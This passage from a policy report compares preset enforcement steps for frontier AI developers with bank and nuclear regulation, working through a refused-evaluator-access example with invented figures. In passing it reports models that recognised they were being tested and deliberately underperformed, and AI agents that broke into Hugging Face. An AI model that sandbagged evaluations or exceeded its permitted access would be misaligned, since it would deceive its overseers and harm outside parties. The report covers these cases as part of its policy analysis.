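A trigger for action against a developer could be a measurement of how dangerous its model is or a clear breach of a duty, such as an overdue report, a missed deadline or a refusal to let evaluators in.

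| | Measured model risk | Plain breach |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A compute-at-risk score above 5 × 10^25 | Evaluators still have no access on the date in the request |
| Who can check it | Specialists who have access to the model | Anyone who has the request and a calendar |
| How a developer could game it | Favourable estimates, weak testing | Thin reports delivered on time, partial access |
| What it misses | Dangers that nobody thought to measure | A developer that meets every duty and has a dangerous model |
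| How the developer can end the penalty | Add safeguards or retrain, which may take months | Hand over what it owes |

Measurements of AI have a weakness that bank accounts lack, because the model being tested can distort the result. Mehta cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse.

Clear breaches, such as missed filings, are much easier to establish, just as the EU has found false accounts easier to punish than deficits. But triggers based on them would have missed several of the worst failures covered in this report. Silicon Valley Bank answered its examiners' letters, and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had a good record under the Action Matrix while acid ate through its reactor lid. An AI developer could likewise file everything on time and still build a system it can't control.

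One way to narrow the gap is to let uncertainty trigger escalation. OpenAI tightened its controls in August when it could not rule out that Astra had a critical capability, and Anthropic had been similarly cautious when it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. A law could require a developer either to make a convincing case by a set date that its model lacks a given capability or to adopt the safeguards for that capability. Doing neither would be a clear breach. NRC staff dealing with Davis-Besse took the opposite approach and in effect demanded proof of danger.

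Such a trigger would go off often. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that soon no leading developer will be able to rule out many dangerous capabilities in its models, so the safeguards would become a routine part of building advanced models. Routine monitoring or isolation would be tolerable, but a routine ban on release would not. Someone would also have to decide which cases are convincing, and that judgement would be as open to leniency as a bank examiner's opinion of a loan.

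It makes sense, then, to attach different consequences to the two kinds of trigger. High measured risk can justify more testing, more inspection and limits on how a developer uses a model, because a false alarm does little harm. Fines and restrictions on sales need a fact that will hold up in court, such as a clear breach.

This division also addresses part of the case against rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of advanced AI start mostly with broad principles and move towards specific rules later. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date, and regulators don't yet know enough to write good ones. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* goes further in arguing that only supervisors with wide discretion can regulate these companies well, although it would allow such discretion only where nothing else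 works.

Both arguments are mainly about what developers have to do. An escalation rule can leave that open and still specify how officials must respond when a developer ignores them. For example, a regulator might decide case by case which model to examine and what to ask for, while the law sets what happens if the developer refuses.

### A refusal of access, day by day

The invented company from earlier has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. In this example, it refuses the Commission's request for access to one of its models for an evaluation. The table compares the current AI Act with a mandatory rule that no legislature has proposed.

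| Day | Present EU law | Illustrative mandatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the deadline passes without access | The Commission may start work on a fine, send a reminder, open a dialogue or wait | It must publish the missed deadline and what the developer still owes |
| 30 | The same choices | It must send preliminary findings and give the developer three weeks to answer |
| 60 | The same choices | It must fine the developer at least 0.6 percent of worldwide turnover, or €120 million |
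| 90 | The same choices, including a restriction on the model if it finds one necessary and appropriate | It must bar the developer from selling the model to new EU customers until the evaluators have access |

The rule has an escape clause that borrows from the bank law and the NRC. The Commission can skip a step if the responsible commissioner and the Commission's president both sign a memo giving their reasons and publish it within a week. The exemption lapses after 30 days, and they must then sign a new memo or take the step. The EU's auditors review every departure from the rule within six months, whether or not anything went wrong. The American reviews cover only banks that failed, so officials who take a risk that works out aren't reviewed.

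Officials would sometimes have good reasons to use the clause. The request might turn out to be unlawful, or granting access might expose the model to theft. During a war or a cyberattack, the needs of the model's users might temporarily matter more than the evaluation.

Two months is very fast for the Commission, which took almost two years to fine X, but the only facts at issue here are what it asked for and what it received. Developers would dispute those too, and would rarely refuse outright. They would offer ordinary remote access when the Commission had asked for the model's internals. Under Mehta's weights, remote access would count for a fifth as much. The request therefore has to state the kind of access, the date and the number of hours, and anything less has to count as a refusal unless the evaluators accept it. Developers could still sue, but the steps would normally continue,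 because under EU law a lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless judges order it.

Suppose that keeping evaluators out is worth €80 million to the developer, perhaps because an evaluation would delay its next release. Under the present law, a one in ten chance of the maximum fine gives it an expected loss of €60 million, so it refuses. Under the mandatory rule, the fine is only €120 million, but if the developer sees an 80 percent chance that officials will impose it, the expected loss is €96 million, before counting lost sales after day 90, so it lets the evaluators in. The rule works as long as the developer believes that officials will follow it at least two times in three. The escape clause can therefore be generous, but the rule fails if the developer expects officials to use the clause half the time.

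### What leniency costs the officials

Whether officials would follow the rule depends on what they themselves stand to lose. In the earlier commitment game, officials lost 4 by enforcing and 2 by being lenient, so a rule had to add more than 2 to the loss from leniency. Enforcing against a leading American developer would lose them more, say 8, because the US government might retaliate, European businesses would complain, and the courts could rule against the Commission.

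Suppose signing and publishing a memo adds 3 to the burden of leniency on officials, bringing it to 5 the first time, and they still prefer leniency to enforcement. Each memo lapses after 30 days, so staying lenient requires a second memo, which raises the total to 8, and then a third, which raises it to 11. Officials who expect the developer to hold out for three months will enforce straight away, because waiting would be a greater burden.

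The weak point is that officials might reissue the first memo with a new date. The second and third memos might then add only 1 each to their burden, for a total of 7, and they would wait. To prevent this, the auditors would have to insist on new reasons each time.

The rule can also make enforcement easier. A commissioner who fines an American company can tell ministers and Washington that the law required it, instead of having to defend the fine as a choice. If that lowers the burden of enforcement from 8 to 4, a single memo with a total burden of 5 is already the worse option. This may be the more useful effect, since it doesn't depend on shaming anybody. All these numbers are invented, and a real quarrel with Washington could be a far greater burden than any memo.

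### No receiver for a model

The FDIC can usually sell a small failed bank over a weekend with little disruption to its customers, which makes mandatory closure tolerable. No public body can do the same for an AI developer by taking over its model, keeping it running safely and finding it a new owner. Switching off a model would hurt the hospitals, shops and programmers that rely on it, so officials would routinely use the escape clause to avoid doing so.

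The rule can end short of closure, though. In the example, the day 90 step stops new sales but does not affect existing customers. A stop can also cover only part of a developer's own work. Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its research computing and cleared each piece of work individually before it resumed, at what the company called great cost. This was, however, a single company acting by choice.

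Large banks have to write plans for their own failure, and Mehta wants developers to write similar plans for interrupting or retiring a model. Writing them would reveal, before a crisis, who depends on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

These proposals don't cover every case. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't take it back, and a ban on sales doesn't affect a model the company uses only internally. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight after the event no longer manages risk effectively once AI systems act by themselves. They mainly discuss firms that use AI in regulated activities, but the point applies more strongly to developers. It is a reason to prefer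 early triggers, such as refused access, to triggers that depend on an accident.

### Rigid rules and a moving technology

Anthropic used to list the controls for future capability levels in advance but concluded that this was "overly rigid". Its repeated changes to its thresholds support that view, as does the failure of capital-based triggers at Silicon Valley Bank. A law that fixed Mehta's scores in 2026 would probably be outdated by 2028.

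This objection is strong against measured triggers but weak against deadlines, because "Give the evaluators access by 1 March" will mean the same thing whatever models can do. Mehta would revise developers' reporting form at least once a year, with a faster route for new dangers, and a law could put measured triggers on the same schedule. He would also let requirements relax when progress slows, arguing that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only tighten.

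Whoever updates the thresholds can also weaken them. American bank regulators chose most of the capital thresholds themselves, and set them low. Applying changes only to new cases would partly solve this, because officials could not move a threshold to rescue a particular company.

### A hostile government

Mehta takes seriously the possibility that the regulator itself could be dangerous. A government with access to every leading model could use safety reports to spy on companies, force them to help its intelligence services, demand hidden access to their systems, or punish developers that had fallen out of favour.

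Preset steps offer some protection against abuse, because officials have to treat friendly and disliked companies alike. But they could also make abuse easier. A hostile government could send a disliked developer a request that no company could meet, and the penalties would follow automatically. If the steps were discretionary, the government would at least have to justify each one.

The limits therefore have to apply to the request for information. Mehta's list includes a legal restriction on how officials can use the information, a ban on collecting more than they need, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, and access to the courts. In the worked example, a judge should be able to quickly pause the countdown to escalation if the Commission makes an improper request.

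He also proposes sunset clauses, under which the whole system expires unless the legislature renews it. This conflicts with precommitment. A developer in a dispute with the regulator a few months before the expiry date has a reason to hold out and lobby, and officials have a reason to delay too. Allowing cases that began before the expiry date to finish would remove most of that incentive, and the legislature could still get rid of a regulator it no longer trusted. People who fear the state more than the companies may still prefer a weaker regulator, and the bank record cannot settle whether they are right.

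### Leaving and repealing

A developer could threaten to leave, but the hypothetical company earns €4 billion a year in the EU and would not give that up to avoid a €120 million fine. It might instead withhold its newest models from European customers, and fear of that would influence officials. A small country acting alone would have much less leverage. Mehta thinks common minimum standards in the US, the EU and one other large jurisdiction would deter most companies from looking for more lenient regulators, though he considers full agreement unrealistic.

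Anthropic's argument about competition also applies to penalties, since a penalty on one company helps rivals elsewhere that may be less careful. The argument is strongest against a forced pause, when the company can do nothing to stop its rivals from catching up. But a developer that has refused access can end the penalty at any time by letting the evaluators in, so falling behind would be largely its own decision.

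Repeal is harder to guard against because no legislature can bind its successors. Lawmakers later weakened both the EU's deficit rules and the American standards for bank assets and earnings. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lobby to weaken escalation rules for AI.

Repeal is slow and public, however, which gives the rule most of its value. France and Germany escaped enforcement in November 2003 because enough ministers voted their way on a single day, but changing the rule took more than a year. A 90-day procedure would usually be over before legislators could change the rule to rescue the company. They could still change it in time to save the next one, but they would have to do so in a recorded vote.
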